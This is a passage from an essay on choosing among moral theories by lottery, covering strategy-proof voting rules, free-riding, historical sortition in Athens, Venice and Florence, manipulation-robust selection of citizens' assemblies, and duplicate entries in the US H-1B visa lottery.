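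T1 is not top-separable, because French is part of its favourite combination but is worse than Portuguese for someone going to Mozambique. Chatterji and Zeng use the same kind of lie to prove that their condition is necessary. Whenever a delegate's preferences are not top-separable, she prefers some combination to another that contains more of her favourite. If all the other delegates rank the better one first, she can secure it by copying their ballots, whereas an honest ballot may produce the worse one.

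Drawing a single ballot to settle all the decisions is strategy-proof whatever the delegates' preferences. A delegate's ballot matters only if the person draws it, and she then gets the whole combination she named. A single draw is therefore safer for a committee that does not know whether its members' theories treat the decisions as separate.

Many moral theories do not evaluate each decision independently of the others. Suppose a parent has two treats to give and two children, Ana and Ben. On a theory that values equality, giving one treat to each child is better than giving both to the same child, so whether Ana should get the second treat depends on who got the first. For a utilitarian, the value of a second donation to a charity may depend on how much good the first has already done.

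Practical limits can also link decisions. Suppose a person is deciding whether to retrain, support her mother and give to charity, but can afford only two of the three. Separate draws might select all three. Roy and Sadhukhan (2023), in *Committee formation under constraints through randomized voting rules on separable domains*, studied a group that chooses a committee by making what amounts to a yes-or-no decision about each candidate, assuming that the voters' preferences are separable. If some committees are impossible, and the restriction does more than rule particular candidates in or out, the only strategy-proof rules under which every possible committee can win are random dictatorships. One draw must then settle the whole committee, and the group can no longer hold an honest majority vote on each candidate.

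### When one decision matters more

Even when decisions are separate, a given decision may matter more on one theory than on another. Suppose that in the first decision, following T1 is worth 10 according to T1, while following T2 is worth 1 according to T2. In the second decision, these values are reversed. If the person settles each decision by an even draw, the expected value is 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 on each theory, however the draws are linked. If the person instead follows T1 in the first decision and T2 in the second, the value is 10 on each theory.

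Separate draws sometimes produce the reverse of this trade. One time in four, T1 wins only the second decision and T2 wins only the first, so each gets 1 when an exchange would have given both 10. A single draw for both decisions avoids this because the same theory wins both. *Random Social Choice Functions on Multidimensional Domains* (2023) shows more generally that when delegates have separable preferences, a strategy-proof rule that is ex post efficient must use a single draw for everything. Chatterji and Zeng (2018), in *On Random Social Choice Functions with the Tops-only Property*, reach the same conclusion for decisions about amounts, where each delegate has an ideal amount for every decision and prefers to be closer to it.

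The single draw is still wasteful before the person makes it, because a certain 10 is better than an expected 5.5 under both theories. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (2022) describes this gap between ex post and ex ante efficiency.

The person can capture the gains from trade without giving anyone a reason to lie if she assigns the first decision to T1 and the second to T2 in advance. This is a generalized random dictatorship that assigns probability 1 to a single sequence. But she has to know what is at stake according to each theory without relying on the delegates' reports.

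Suppose the person instead asks the delegates for their preferences. She announces that if they disagree about both decisions and each cares more about a different one, each will get her way on the one she cares about more. Otherwise, the person will draw lots. Now suppose the theories actually agree about the second decision. If both delegates are honest, there is no trade, and T1 expects 5 from the draw on the first decision and 1 from the second, for a total of 6. If T1's delegate pretends to disagree about the second decision, she can "concede" it in exchange for the first. T1 then gets 10 + 1 = 11, and T2's expected value falls from 10.5 to 10.

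Some compromises require neither trades nor lotteries. If every decision concerns an amount and each theory prefers amounts closer to its ideal, the person can take the credence-weighted median in each decision separately. Chatterji and Zeng consider unanimous and strategy-proof rules that always give some chance to a combination that two opposing camps both rank second. They show that, across a broad class of possible preferences, such rules exist only in this kind of case. Generalized random dictatorships sometimes select such a combination. If T1's favourite is (a, a), T2's is (b, b) and both rank (a, b) second, drawing opposite theories for the two decisions selects (a, b) half the time. But generalized random dictatorships can only combine parts that some delegate ranks first.

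### Compensating theories that lost before

Many people would give a theory that lost the last decision a better chance in the next one. This seems fair and avoids long runs of bad luck, but it rewards delegates for appearing to have lost.

Suppose three equally credible theories agree about one decision and disagree about a second. Each theory assigns a value of 1 to getting its preferred option in the first decision and 2 in the second. The person draws lots among the theories for the first decision. She then draws lots for the second among only the theories that lost the first, or among all three if none lost. If the theories' delegates report their preferences honestly, each theory's preferred option is chosen in the first decision and has a 1/3 chance of being chosen in the second. Each theory's expected value is 1 + (1/3 × 2) ≈ 1.67.

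T1's delegate could instead vote for an option that nobody wants in the first decision. Two times out of three, the person draws another delegate's ballot and picks the option that T1 favours. T1 appears to have lost, so it gets the second decision to itself, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3. One time in three, the person draws T1's false ballot and T1 gets nothing from either decision. T1's expected value is 2, so it does better by lying. It would gain even more from the lie if the person settled the first decision by majority vote, because it would then get 3 for certain.

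If each of the three delegates votes for a different option that nobody wants, the first decision always produces an unwanted outcome and each theory's expected value falls to 0.67.

The person can avoid this by compensating theories whose ballots she did not draw, whether or not the first decision went their way. Suppose she draws one theory for the first decision and then one of the remaining two for the second. Each theory still has a 1/3 chance of deciding the second question, whatever its delegate reports. Feigned dissent would reduce T1's expected value from 1.67 to 1.33, because the false ballot might determine the first decision and would not improve T1's chance in the second. The drawback is that the theory she draws first loses its chance in the second decision even when everyone agreed about the first, so that drawing it made no difference.

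#### Free-riding in multi-issue votes

Researchers who study voting on several issues call this kind of lie free-riding. In *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023) define it as opposing an option that one actually supports and that will win anyway. Their voters mark the options they approve of in each decision. In one example, a hundred voters face four decisions, and in each decision 66 approve only of A, 33 only of B and one only of C.

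| Rule | Outcome of the four decisions |
|---|---|
| Most approvals wins each decision | A, A, A, A |
| Proportional approval voting | A, A, A, B |
| Leximin | A, A, B, C |

Proportional approval voting counts a voter's first win as 1, her second as 1/2, her third as 1/3 and so on. It selects the set of outcomes with the highest total. Leximin makes the least successful voter's number of wins as high as possible, then the next least successful voter's, and so on. It gives the lone supporter of C as many wins as the 33 supporters of B, so it would represent a person's credences poorly.

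Lackner and colleagues examine two large families of rules, which contain all three of these. In both families, only the rule that picks the option with the most approvals in each decision is immune to free-riding, because it ignores what happened in the other decisions. That rule also gives a permanent minority nothing. *Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) describes a similar restriction for voters who rank the options. For a broad range of preferences, strategy-proof rules that don't use chance must settle each decision using only the voters' favourites in that decision.

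Free-riding can backfire when a group takes its decisions one after another. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and five decisions, under a rule designed to raise the lowest number of wins any voter has at each step. If the first voter is honest, she wins the second, fourth and fifth decisions. If she pretends to oppose the winner of the second decision, the rule compensates her immediately by giving her the third. It then no longer favours her, and she loses the fourth and fifth.

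To find out how often this happens, they simulated 1,000 elections, each with 20 voters, 20 decisions and four options per decision. They placed voters and options at random points in a square, and each voter approved of the options closest to her. Of the opportunities for free-riding that would change a voter's number of wins, an average of 3.7 percent would reduce it under a sequential version of proportional approval voting, and 17.2 percent under sequential leximin.

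The paper concludes that free-riding is less tempting than it looks, but a 3.7 percent risk is a weak deterrent, especially to a delegate who expects to gain in most of the other cases. Two of the paper's other observations may matter more to an ethics committee. First, a voter may need to know everyone's preferences in all the decisions to tell whether a particular lie will help, and committee members rarely know what they will have to decide next year. Second, the other members may notice the lie and ask for an explanation, for example if a Kantian votes in favour of deceiving a patient.

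#### Weaker promises of honesty

Borodin and Lueger (2026), in *Online Temporal Voting*, consider groups that learn about each decision only when it arises. They find that several rules that compensate past losers are strategy-proof in the limited sense that no voter can get a better result in the current decision by lying about it. This is enough for voters who care mainly about the present or know nothing about future decisions. It offers less protection against delegates for moral theories, since a utilitarian delegate, for example, would accept a small risk now for a larger benefit later.

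Another way to relax the requirement is to rule out only lies that carry no risk for the liar. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2026) considers elections that fill several seats, in which a voter can free-ride by leaving off her ballot candidates who would win without her vote. One of its standards counts a rule as vulnerable only if such a lie could help her and could never leave her worse off.

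Full strategy-proofness and exact proportionality may be incompatible for rules that do not use chance. Borodin and Lueger report that Dominik Peters proved this by computer for elections with several seats, and that the corresponding claim for a series of decisions is plausible but unproved. They also show that the conflict nearly disappears in the long run. A rule they call Serial Dictator is fully strategy-proof, and the number of decisions it gives a group falls short of the group's proportional share by at most a constant, however many decisions there are.

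A simple rota has this property. If Kira's hundred delegates take turns deciding questions, Animal Welfare's ten delegates will decide 100 of the next 1,000. None of them can gain by lying when her turn comes, provided her preferences are separable.

### Plans that every theory considers worse

Gustafsson objects that My Favourite Theory can lead to choices that are worse according to every theory, and he illustrates this with an example involving moral evidence. Suppose a person finds T1 and T2 equally credible but is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60 percent. She will then choose between a bold option and a safe one. The bold option is worth 5 on whichever theory the argument supports and 1 on the other. The safe option is worth 4 on both.

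Under My Favourite Theory, she always chooses the bold option. If T1 is true, the argument has a 60 percent chance of supporting it, so her policy's expected value on T1 is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. It is also 3.4 on T2. Planning to choose the safe option would have been better on both theories, and she can see this without comparing the two theories' units.

Gustafsson does not discuss lotteries, but the same calculation shows that they only reduce the loss:

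| Procedure | Expected value on each theory |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | 3.4 |
| Theory lottery, drawn after reading the argument | 3.64 |
| Theory lottery, drawn before reading the argument | 3.7 |
| Always choosing the safe option | 4 |

The options in this example depend on which theory the argument supports, which may seem odd. But the same problem arises in a longer example of Gustafsson's, in which chance determines the options independently of the argument.

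The person could make a plan before reading the argument and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore moral evidence, and that nothing makes the time when she planned more important than the time when she acts. The first objection seems weaker here, because she took the argument into account when she made the plan. But once she has read it, the theory she finds more credible favours breaking the plan.

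Bargaining delegates face the same difficulty. Before the argument appears, the later draw has an expected value of 3.64 for each theory, so both delegates would agree to the safe option. Once the argument appears, the draw is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.6 to the theory it supports, and that theory's delegate will refuse to settle for 4. The delegates can reach the better plan only if they negotiate early and the person holds them to their agreement.

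Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem as long as the person keeps the same exchange rate between the theories' units. Gustafsson suspects that any such rate is arbitrary, but thinks even an arbitrary one may be worth having because it makes her choices consistent with one another.

### One meal or a whole life

Newberry and Ord ask how much a moral parliament should decide at once. Kira could convene it for a single dinner, for all her dinners or for every choice she will ever make. The more choices it considers together, the more room it has for compromise and the less likely her choices are to work against each other. If it considers all of them together, it won't settle on a sequence that is worse than another available one according to every theory. But nobody can think through a lifetime of decisions in advance, so Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense and convening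 the parliament for well-defined choices with significant moral stakes.

A lottery is easier to apply to a whole life than a parliament is. Kira could draw one theory and follow it from then on, without having to foresee any of her choices. Her actions would fit together as well as that theory allows, and her delegates would have no reason to lie. But she would have a 10 percent chance of living by a theory that she is 90 percent confident is false. She would also be bound by the credences she had on the day of the draw, even if she later rejected the theory completely.

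She could avoid being bound in this way by drawing a number from 1 to 100, instead of a theory, and keeping it for life. At first, Human Welfare covers the numbers up to 40, Vertebrate Welfare those from 41 to 70, Animal Welfare those from 71 to 80 and No Pork the rest. If she draws 35, she follows Human Welfare until her credence in it falls below 35 percent, and then switches to Vertebrate Welfare. She switches theories only when her credences change. But because she knows her number, she also knows exactly how far her credences would have to change for her to escape a theory whose demands she dislikes.

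Holding a separate draw for each decision makes a person's life less coherent, but it makes the share of decisions each theory wins more predictable. Over ten decisions, a theory with 10 percent of her credence has a 35 percent chance of never winning. Over a hundred, it wins ten on average, with a standard deviation of three, so it will usually win between four and sixteen. Over 10,000, its share will usually be within 0.6 percentage points of 10 percent. The result approaches what would happen if she could divide her resources among the theories in proportion to her credence in each.

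This works only if the decisions are of similar importance. Someone who draws lots every evening over dinner and once over whether to have children has not spread her risk well, because the draw about children matters far more than the others. If one of the hundred decisions matters as much as the other 99 together, the standard deviation of the theory's share, measured by importance, rises from 3 to about 15 percentage points.

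A proportional split does not suit every theory either. If a theory with half the credence favors a project that needs ten successive steps, the project has a 50 percent chance of success with a single draw for all ten, but only about a 0.1 percent chance with a separate draw for each. Strict prohibitions also need every decision to go their way, since a single violation breaks them.

For decisions that are separate and similar in importance, Kira can get an exact split much sooner by dealing from a shuffled deck. She could write the names of her theories on a hundred cards in proportion to her credences and deal one for each decision without putting it back. Before she deals any cards, Animal Welfare has a 10 percent chance of winning each decision, as it would with separate draws, but it is certain to win ten of the hundred. The order of the cards does not depend on what the delegates report,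 so this is another generalized random dictatorship.

Whoever controls the timetable can exploit the deck. If Kira has five cards left and knows that none of them is No Pork, she can save her most tempting pork dinners for that week. A rota is even easier to exploit, since everyone knows whose turn is next and can bring forward or delay a decision. With separate draws, the odds are the same every time, so Kira gains nothing by waiting.

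## What selection by lot has shown in practice

Governments have drawn lots for public posts for about 2,500 years, often to stop rich or well-connected people from deciding who got them. People who wanted a particular result usually found it easier to tamper with the names that went into the draw, or to lie about themselves to improve their odds, than to rig the draw itself.

### Athens, Venice and Florence

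The Athenians of the fourth century BC elected their generals but drew lots for most other offices, including the Council of 500, which prepared the assembly's business. Their most elaborate draws were for juries. In the fifth century, officials had assigned each juror to one court for a year, so anyone with a case coming up could find out who would hear it. *The Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from Aristotle's school, names the general Anytus as the first man to bribe a jury, in about 409 BC. The Athenians later moved the draw to the morning of the trial.

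The Athenians chose jurors with a stone slab called a kleroterion, which had columns of narrow slots and a tube at its side for black and white balls. Each man who wanted to serve that day brought a ticket with his name on it. An attendant pushed the tickets into the slots, and the presiding official released the balls one at a time. If the first ball was white, everyone whose ticket was in the top row served, and if it was black, they all went home. The second ball decided the second row, and so on. Another draw then sent each juror to a particular court. According to the treatise, the Athenians even chose the attendant by lot, because a permanent one might cheat.

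The treatise also records that Athens once let its local districts fill some offices by lot among their own members, and that the districts sold the posts. The Athenians responded by drawing most of these officials from whole tribes, each of which combined many districts.

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the Venetians elected their head of state, the doge, through alternating draws and votes. They first drew 30 members of the Great Council, the assembly of nobles, and then cut the 30 to nine by another draw. The nine elected 40 people, a draw cut these to 12, and the process continued:

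| Electors left after the draw | Number of people they elected | Votes each person needed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40 | 7 |
| 12 | 25 | 9 |
| 9 | 45 | 7 |
| 11 | 41 | 9 |

The last 41 elected the doge, who needed 25 votes. The draws made it hard to know whom to bribe, and the high thresholds made it hard for one faction to control a round. A faction with 60 percent of the council would have held at least seven of the first nine places only about 23 percent of the time. But the final choice was an ordinary vote, in which the 41 could bargain and vote strategically. Poorer nobles regularly sold their votes for lesser offices, a practice the Venetians called *broglio*.

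From 1328, the Florentines drew their chief magistrates, the priors, from bags of names every two months. A committee first voted on which citizens were fit for office, and officials called *accoppiatori* put the approved names into the bags. In 1433 a rival faction exiled the banker Cosimo de' Medici but did not remove his friends' names from the bags. A year later the draw produced priors who favoured him, and they called him home.

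Cosimo's party avoided the same mistake by letting the *accoppiatori* fill the bags by hand with a few trusted names. The draws continued every two months, and nobody had to rig them because any name drawn was acceptable to the party. When the city went back to putting more names in the bags in the 1450s, the Medici began to lose control, and in 1458 they summoned a public assembly under armed guard to restore the earlier system.

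A theory lottery has the same weakness. Someone can bias the result without tampering with the draw, by choosing which theories to list or by inflating the credence given to a favourite.

### Choosing a citizens' assembly

In a modern citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public spend several days hearing from experts, discussing a policy question and making recommendations. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to changes in the constitution. France has held national assemblies on climate change and assisted dying, and Germany has held one on nutrition. Paris, Brussels and the German-speaking region of Belgium have permanent assemblies.

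Most people decline invitations to join a citizens' assembly, so organisers select members in two stages, which *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) describes. Organisers first send thousands of invitations, and the people who accept form a pool of volunteers. They then draw a panel from the pool, subject to quotas for characteristics such as age, education and political opinion. A panel of 100 for Wisconsin, for example, might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters.

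For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households to fill 110 places. About 1,700 people volunteered, or slightly under 6 percent. Response rates are often lower, and volunteers tend to be better educated and more interested in the subject than people who decline. Without quotas, a random draw from the volunteers would reproduce this bias.

The first stage may not be a simple draw either. In Germany, each municipality keeps its own register of residents, so organisers can invite people from only a limited number of municipalities. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies*, by Gölz, Maly and colleagues, presents ways to choose the municipalities that still give every resident of the country the same chance of an invitation.

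Some people drop out after the draw, so organisers keep alternates ready. In data from 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people with less secure housing and those with the least education.

### Lying to get a seat

Quotas give volunteers a reason to lie about themselves. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. In the population, 80 percent of people are more concerned about climate change and 20 percent are less concerned, so the organisers reserve eight seats for the first group and two for the second. But 96 of the 100 volunteers are more concerned and only four are less concerned.

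A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats, so her chance is about 8 percent. If she claims to be less concerned, she competes with four others for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 percent. She may also take a seat from the group that the quota was meant to protect. The organisers cannot check her opinion, and she can easily guess that people who care less about the climate volunteer less often.

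No method of drawing the panel removes this incentive. If groups volunteer at different rates and the panel must match the population, members of different groups must have different chances of being selected. But the method does affect how much someone can gain by lying.

Many organisers use an algorithm called Leximin, which makes the lowest chance of selection in the pool as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. Flanigan and colleagues prove that a single lie can raise a volunteer's chance under Leximin from zero to certainty. Their proof uses two characteristics, which could be where people live and whether they have a degree.

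Suppose a panel of ten must have five city dwellers and five country dwellers, and also five graduates and five non-graduates. The pool has 980 city graduates, ten city non-graduates, ten country graduates and no country non-graduates. The five non-graduates must all come from the city and so fill all five of its seats, which leaves the 980 city graduates with no chance of being selected.

Now one city graduate claims to be a non-graduate from the country. If she gets a seat, only four city non-graduates are needed, which leaves a city seat for one honest city graduate. The other 979 city graduates have the lowest chances in the pool, and the only way to raise them is to select the liar more often. Leximin therefore selects her every time, which gives each of the others a 1 in 979 chance.

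Groups can gain even more from this lie. If four city graduates tell it, all four get seats and make room for four honest city graduates, so city graduates hold eight of the ten seats. Flanigan and colleagues measure three kinds of damage: how much liars can raise one of their own members' chance of selection, how much they can lower an outsider's chance, and how many seats they can expect to move from one group to another.

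### Making lies less profitable

Leximin is easy to exploit because it protects people with low chances without limiting anyone's high chance. Flanigan and colleagues propose penalising large departures from the average chance instead. They measure the departures with what mathematicians call an ℓₚ norm, in which a higher value of *p* puts more weight on the largest ones. For a panel of *k* people and a pool of *n* volunteers, a liar can gain at most an amount proportional to

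k / n^(1 − 1/p)

When *p* is 2, quadrupling the pool halves this limit. As *p* grows, the limit approaches *k*/*n*, and the method comes closer to minimising the highest chance of selection any volunteer has. No method in the class studied can make the gain shrink faster than *k*/*n* does as the pool grows.

The tests used eight real pools, enlarged by copying every volunteer several times. As the pools grew, the gain from lying soon fell under the new methods but stayed high under Leximin. One successful strategy, claiming whichever characteristics were scarcest in the pool, required no access to the algorithm. But the new methods had a serious drawback, because in all eight cases they left at least one honest volunteer with no chance of selection.

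Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to avoid both extremes with a method called Goldilocks. It minimises

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

The first part of the Goldilocks objective grows when someone's chance of selection is too high, and the second grows when someone's chance is too low. On real data, Goldilocks kept the lowest chance nearly as high as Leximin's and the highest chance nearly as low as possible.

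De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead make every panel that satisfies the quotas equally likely. Redrawing ten names until they satisfied the quotas would achieve this but take far too long, so their algorithm counts the possible panels and uses the counts to guide the draw. It worked for 78 of 86 real cases. The eight failures all involved at least eight characteristics.

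De Azevedo and Gölz prove that under this maximum-entropy method the gain from lying also shrinks at the best possible rate as the pool grows. But it can take a very large pool for this to help. Suppose the pool in the city and country example is ten times as large, with 9,800 city graduates, 100 city non-graduates and 100 country graduates. If one city graduate lies, the methods give these chances:

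| Method | Liar's chance | Chance of each honest city graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 100% | 1 in 9,799 |
| Maximum entropy | 96% | about 1 in 10,200 |
| Goldilocks | 10% | about 1 in 99,000 |
| Minimising the highest chance | 5% | about 1 in 198,000 |

The maximum-entropy method favours the liar because a panel that includes her can also include any one of 9,799 honest city graduates, so there are very many such panels. If the pool kept the same proportions, it would need about a million volunteers to bring her chance down to 20 percent.

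This pool is unusually lopsided, but real pools also produce very high chances of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz compared four methods, including Leximin, Goldilocks and their own, on 47 real cases. Under each method, at least half of the cases had at least one volunteer who was certain or almost certain to be selected. A volunteer who can guess which combination of characteristics the organisers need has a strong reason to claim it.

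Some remedies do not require a new algorithm. Organisers can recruit a larger pool, or drop quotas for characteristics that are hard to check and strongly affect who volunteers. Flanigan and colleagues estimate that even doubling the usual pool size would substantially reduce the gains from lying.

#### Letting the public check the draw

Volunteers also have to trust that the organisers are drawing at random. Some organisers use an algorithm to prepare a numbered list of panels, usually 1,000, publish the list without names, and then pick one number in public. Anyone can work out a volunteer's chance of being selected by counting the panels that include her, so someone on 80 of the 1,000 panels has an 8 percent chance.

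The maximum-entropy method spreads its probability over so many panels that a short list represents it less accurately. De Azevedo and Gölz calculate that for a pool of 1,000 people, a list of 10,000 panels would almost always keep each person's chance of being selected within 2.5 percentage points of the intended chance. They also point out that an unpredictable panel is harder to bribe, which is why the Athenians drew juries on the morning of the trial.

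### Do people tell the truth when it pays?

Nobody can gain by lying under a strategy-proof rule, but people may not realise this. Economists have tested whether they do with random serial dictatorship, in which people take turns in a random order and each receives the remaining object she ranked highest. Lying can't help her, because if somebody else has already taken her first choice, the procedure moves on to her second anyway.

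*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reviews these experiments. In one that Shengwu Li published in 2017, groups of four people competed for four money prizes of different values. When they submitted ranked lists of the prizes in advance, only 64 percent of games ended as they would have if everyone had been honest. When they chose from the remaining prizes as their turns came, 93 percent did. The most common mistake on the lists was to swap the two best prizes. Li repeated the experiment with prizes twelve times as large, and the results with lists were no better.

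Li explains the difference by what he calls obvious strategy-proofness. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a person could first deviate from honesty, the worst result of being honest is at least as good as the best result of deviating. Someone who picks from the prizes still available gets the one she picks, but someone who submits a ranked list has to imagine what others might take, and may fear wasting her top place on a prize she won't get.

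Later experiments found a similar pattern. In *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020), Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov asked people to rank eight objects and counted a ranking as truthful only if all eight were in the correct order. Under serial dictatorship, 72 percent of people ranked truthfully. In the obviously strategy-proof version, where people chose in turn, 98 percent behaved honestly. For top trading cycles, a more complicated strategy-proof rule in which people exchange objects, the figures were 56 and 77 percent. *Strategy-Proofness of Stochastic Assignment Mechanisms* (Schmelzer, 2018) also found more honest play under random serial dictatorship than under top trading cycles.

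New doctors make these mistakes too, not only students playing for small sums. In the United States, a central algorithm matches new doctors to hospital training posts, and computer simulations suggest that an applicant could gain by misreporting preferences in only about one case in 10,000. The organisers tell applicants to rank posts honestly, yet *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) reports that 17 percent of applicants in one survey said they had not. In an experiment with medical students who had recently gone through the match, 23 percent submitted false rankings.

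These procedures give each person a different object, whereas a vote gives everyone the same result. A random ballot is also simpler than a list, because each voter names only one option. But people used to ordinary elections might still abandon a favourite that has little support, even though voting for it would always raise its chance of being chosen.

The experiments suggest that an ethics committee could reduce such mistakes by drawing one member at random and then asking her to choose. She gets whatever she names, so she has nothing to gain by naming anything but her favourite. If members instead fill in ballots before the draw, honesty is still their best strategy, but not obviously so, because an honest member might see her last choice win on someone else's ballot, while a dishonest one might see her favourite win the same way.

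Drawing the deciding member before anyone states a choice has two disadvantages. The committee doesn't learn what the other members would have chosen, and everyone knows whom to pressure. The Athenian solution to the pressure would be to have the member choose as soon as she is drawn.

### Extra entries in the US visa lottery

The H-1B visa lets American employers hire skilled foreign workers. Employers want more of these visas than the law allows each year, so US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a lottery. In 2020 it introduced electronic registration, which let employers enter the lottery for $10 per worker. The agency counted each registration as a separate entry, so a worker registered by three employers had three entries.

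Several employers may genuinely want to hire the same person, but the rule also rewarded companies that registered her merely to improve her odds. In the lottery for the 2024 fiscal year, the agency selected about a quarter of eligible registrations. A worker with one entry therefore had about a 25 percent chance, and a worker with three had about 1 − 0.75³, or 58 percent. The agency's figures, which WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics* reproduces, show how quickly the practice spread:

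| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | Registrations for workers with more than one |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 |

By the 2024 H-1B lottery, more than half of the entries were for people who had been entered more than once. SHRM's *FY 2024 H-1B Data Underscores Need Modernization US Immigration System* describes concerns that some companies were working together, and reports that the agency had opened extensive fraud investigations and was preparing to refer cases for prosecution.

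The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving the H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program Integrity* (2024) changed the rule in February 2024. The agency now identifies each worker by passport and enters her once, however many employers register her, according to NAFSA's *USCIS Rule Improving H-1B Registration Selection Process and Program*. In the next lottery, registrations for workers who had more than one fell by 88 percent. The number of distinct workers hardly changed, at about 442,000, according to BAL's *USCIS data shows drop in H-1B registrations this year*. This is good evidence that most of the duplicates had been attempts to gain extra chances. The further fall in the 2026 lottery is harder to interpret, because the registration fee had risen to $215.

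The lottery for fiscal 2027 was the first to be weighted by wage level, under another new rule that took effect in February 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). Workers in the highest of four wage levels get four entries and those in the lowest get one. SHRM's *USCIS Reaches FY2027 H-1B Visa Cap* puts registrations at 211,600, down 38.5 percent, with the lowest wage level making up only 17.7 percent of those selected. The weighting cannot explain the whole drop, since the government had also imposed a $100,000 charge on many new H-1B petitions. The weighting also creates a new temptation for employers to overstate the wage level of a job, which could improve a worker's odds even though multiple registrations no longer do.

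### From panels of people to panels of theories

The members of a citizens' assembly discuss the issue and then usually vote, so the lot decides who votes and not what wins. A person could use the same design for moral theories by drawing several delegates and letting the majority decide. Suppose she has 60 percent credence in one theory and 40 percent in another, the theories favour different options, and she draws an odd number of delegates, *m*, independently. The first theory wins if it has more than half of them:

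P(first theory wins) = the sum, over every whole number *j* greater than *m*/2, of C(*m*, *j*) × 0.6ʲ × 0.4ᵐ⁻ʲ

Here C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* delegates out of *m*. With one delegate, the procedure is the theory lottery and the probability is 0.60. With 11 delegates it is about 0.75, and with 101 it is about 0.98. A large panel therefore gives nearly the same result as majority rule, and the less credible theory loses almost all its influence.

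Quotas would remove any remaining randomness. If the panel must match the person's credences, 60 of every 100 delegates represent the first theory, and it always wins. Assembly organisers want a representative panel because they cannot seat the whole population. Imaginary delegates have no such limit, so she could seat all of them and skip the draw.

With three or more options, a larger panel also brings back strategic voting. In the 40/35/25 example, T2's delegates rank the options B, A, C, and under the Borda rule they could make B win by falsely moving A to the bottom. If the person draws delegates at random, lets them use this rule and breaks ties by lot, the lie has these effects:

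| Delegates drawn | B's chance if T2's delegates are honest | B's chance if they lie | C's chance if they are honest | C's chance if they lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 28% | 39% | 12% | 23% |
| 101 | Under 1% | 64% | Under 1% | 1% |

A single delegate cannot gain by lying, because her first choice wins either way. With three delegates, the lie helps B, T2's favourite, but helps C about as much, so it benefits T2 only if, by T2's standards, A is closer to C than to B. With 101 delegates, the lie gives B a 64 percent chance of winning at almost no risk. The success of large assemblies is therefore no evidence that a theory lottery would work well, since much of what makes an assembly representative also makes its vote easier to manipulate.

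The history of lotteries is more useful for showing what can go wrong in the steps around the draw. The Florentine bags show why a committee should not let one member write the list of theories and credences, even if the draw is honest.

The public draws suggest a way to stop someone from redrawing until she likes the result. Kira could announce on Monday that the last two digits of Friday's national lottery number will determine which theory she follows, and publish a list that assigns the hundred possible endings to her theories in proportion to her credences. Her friends could then check the result, and she would have no excuse for a second draw.

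The visa lottery shows that people submit extra entries when each one brings another chance. A person who gives every theory on her list an equal chance invites the same abuse, because splitting a theory into several versions raises its total chance. Theories have nothing like a passport to identify them, so it may be hard to tell whether two versions are the same theory, but she can avoid the question by dividing the original theory's credence between them.

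The main problem for citizens' assemblies is that people decline invitations, which skews the pool. Someone deliberating alone with a lottery among moral theories does not have this problem, because her credences set each theory's chance of being drawn. She needs no quotas to correct the pool, so nobody can gain by claiming a scarce characteristic. She also does not need the secrecy and speed of the Athenian draw, which guarded against bribery, because her delegates are imaginary.

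Both problems also arise when real people represent the theories. Suppose an ethics committee reserves four seats for utilitarians and two for Kantians, and 40 utilitarians and two Kantians apply. A utilitarian who tells the truth has a 10 percent chance of a seat. If she claims to be a Kantian, she competes with two others for two seats, and her chance rises to 67 percent. If the committee later draws her ballot, Kantianism's share of the lottery will go to the option utilitarianism recommends.
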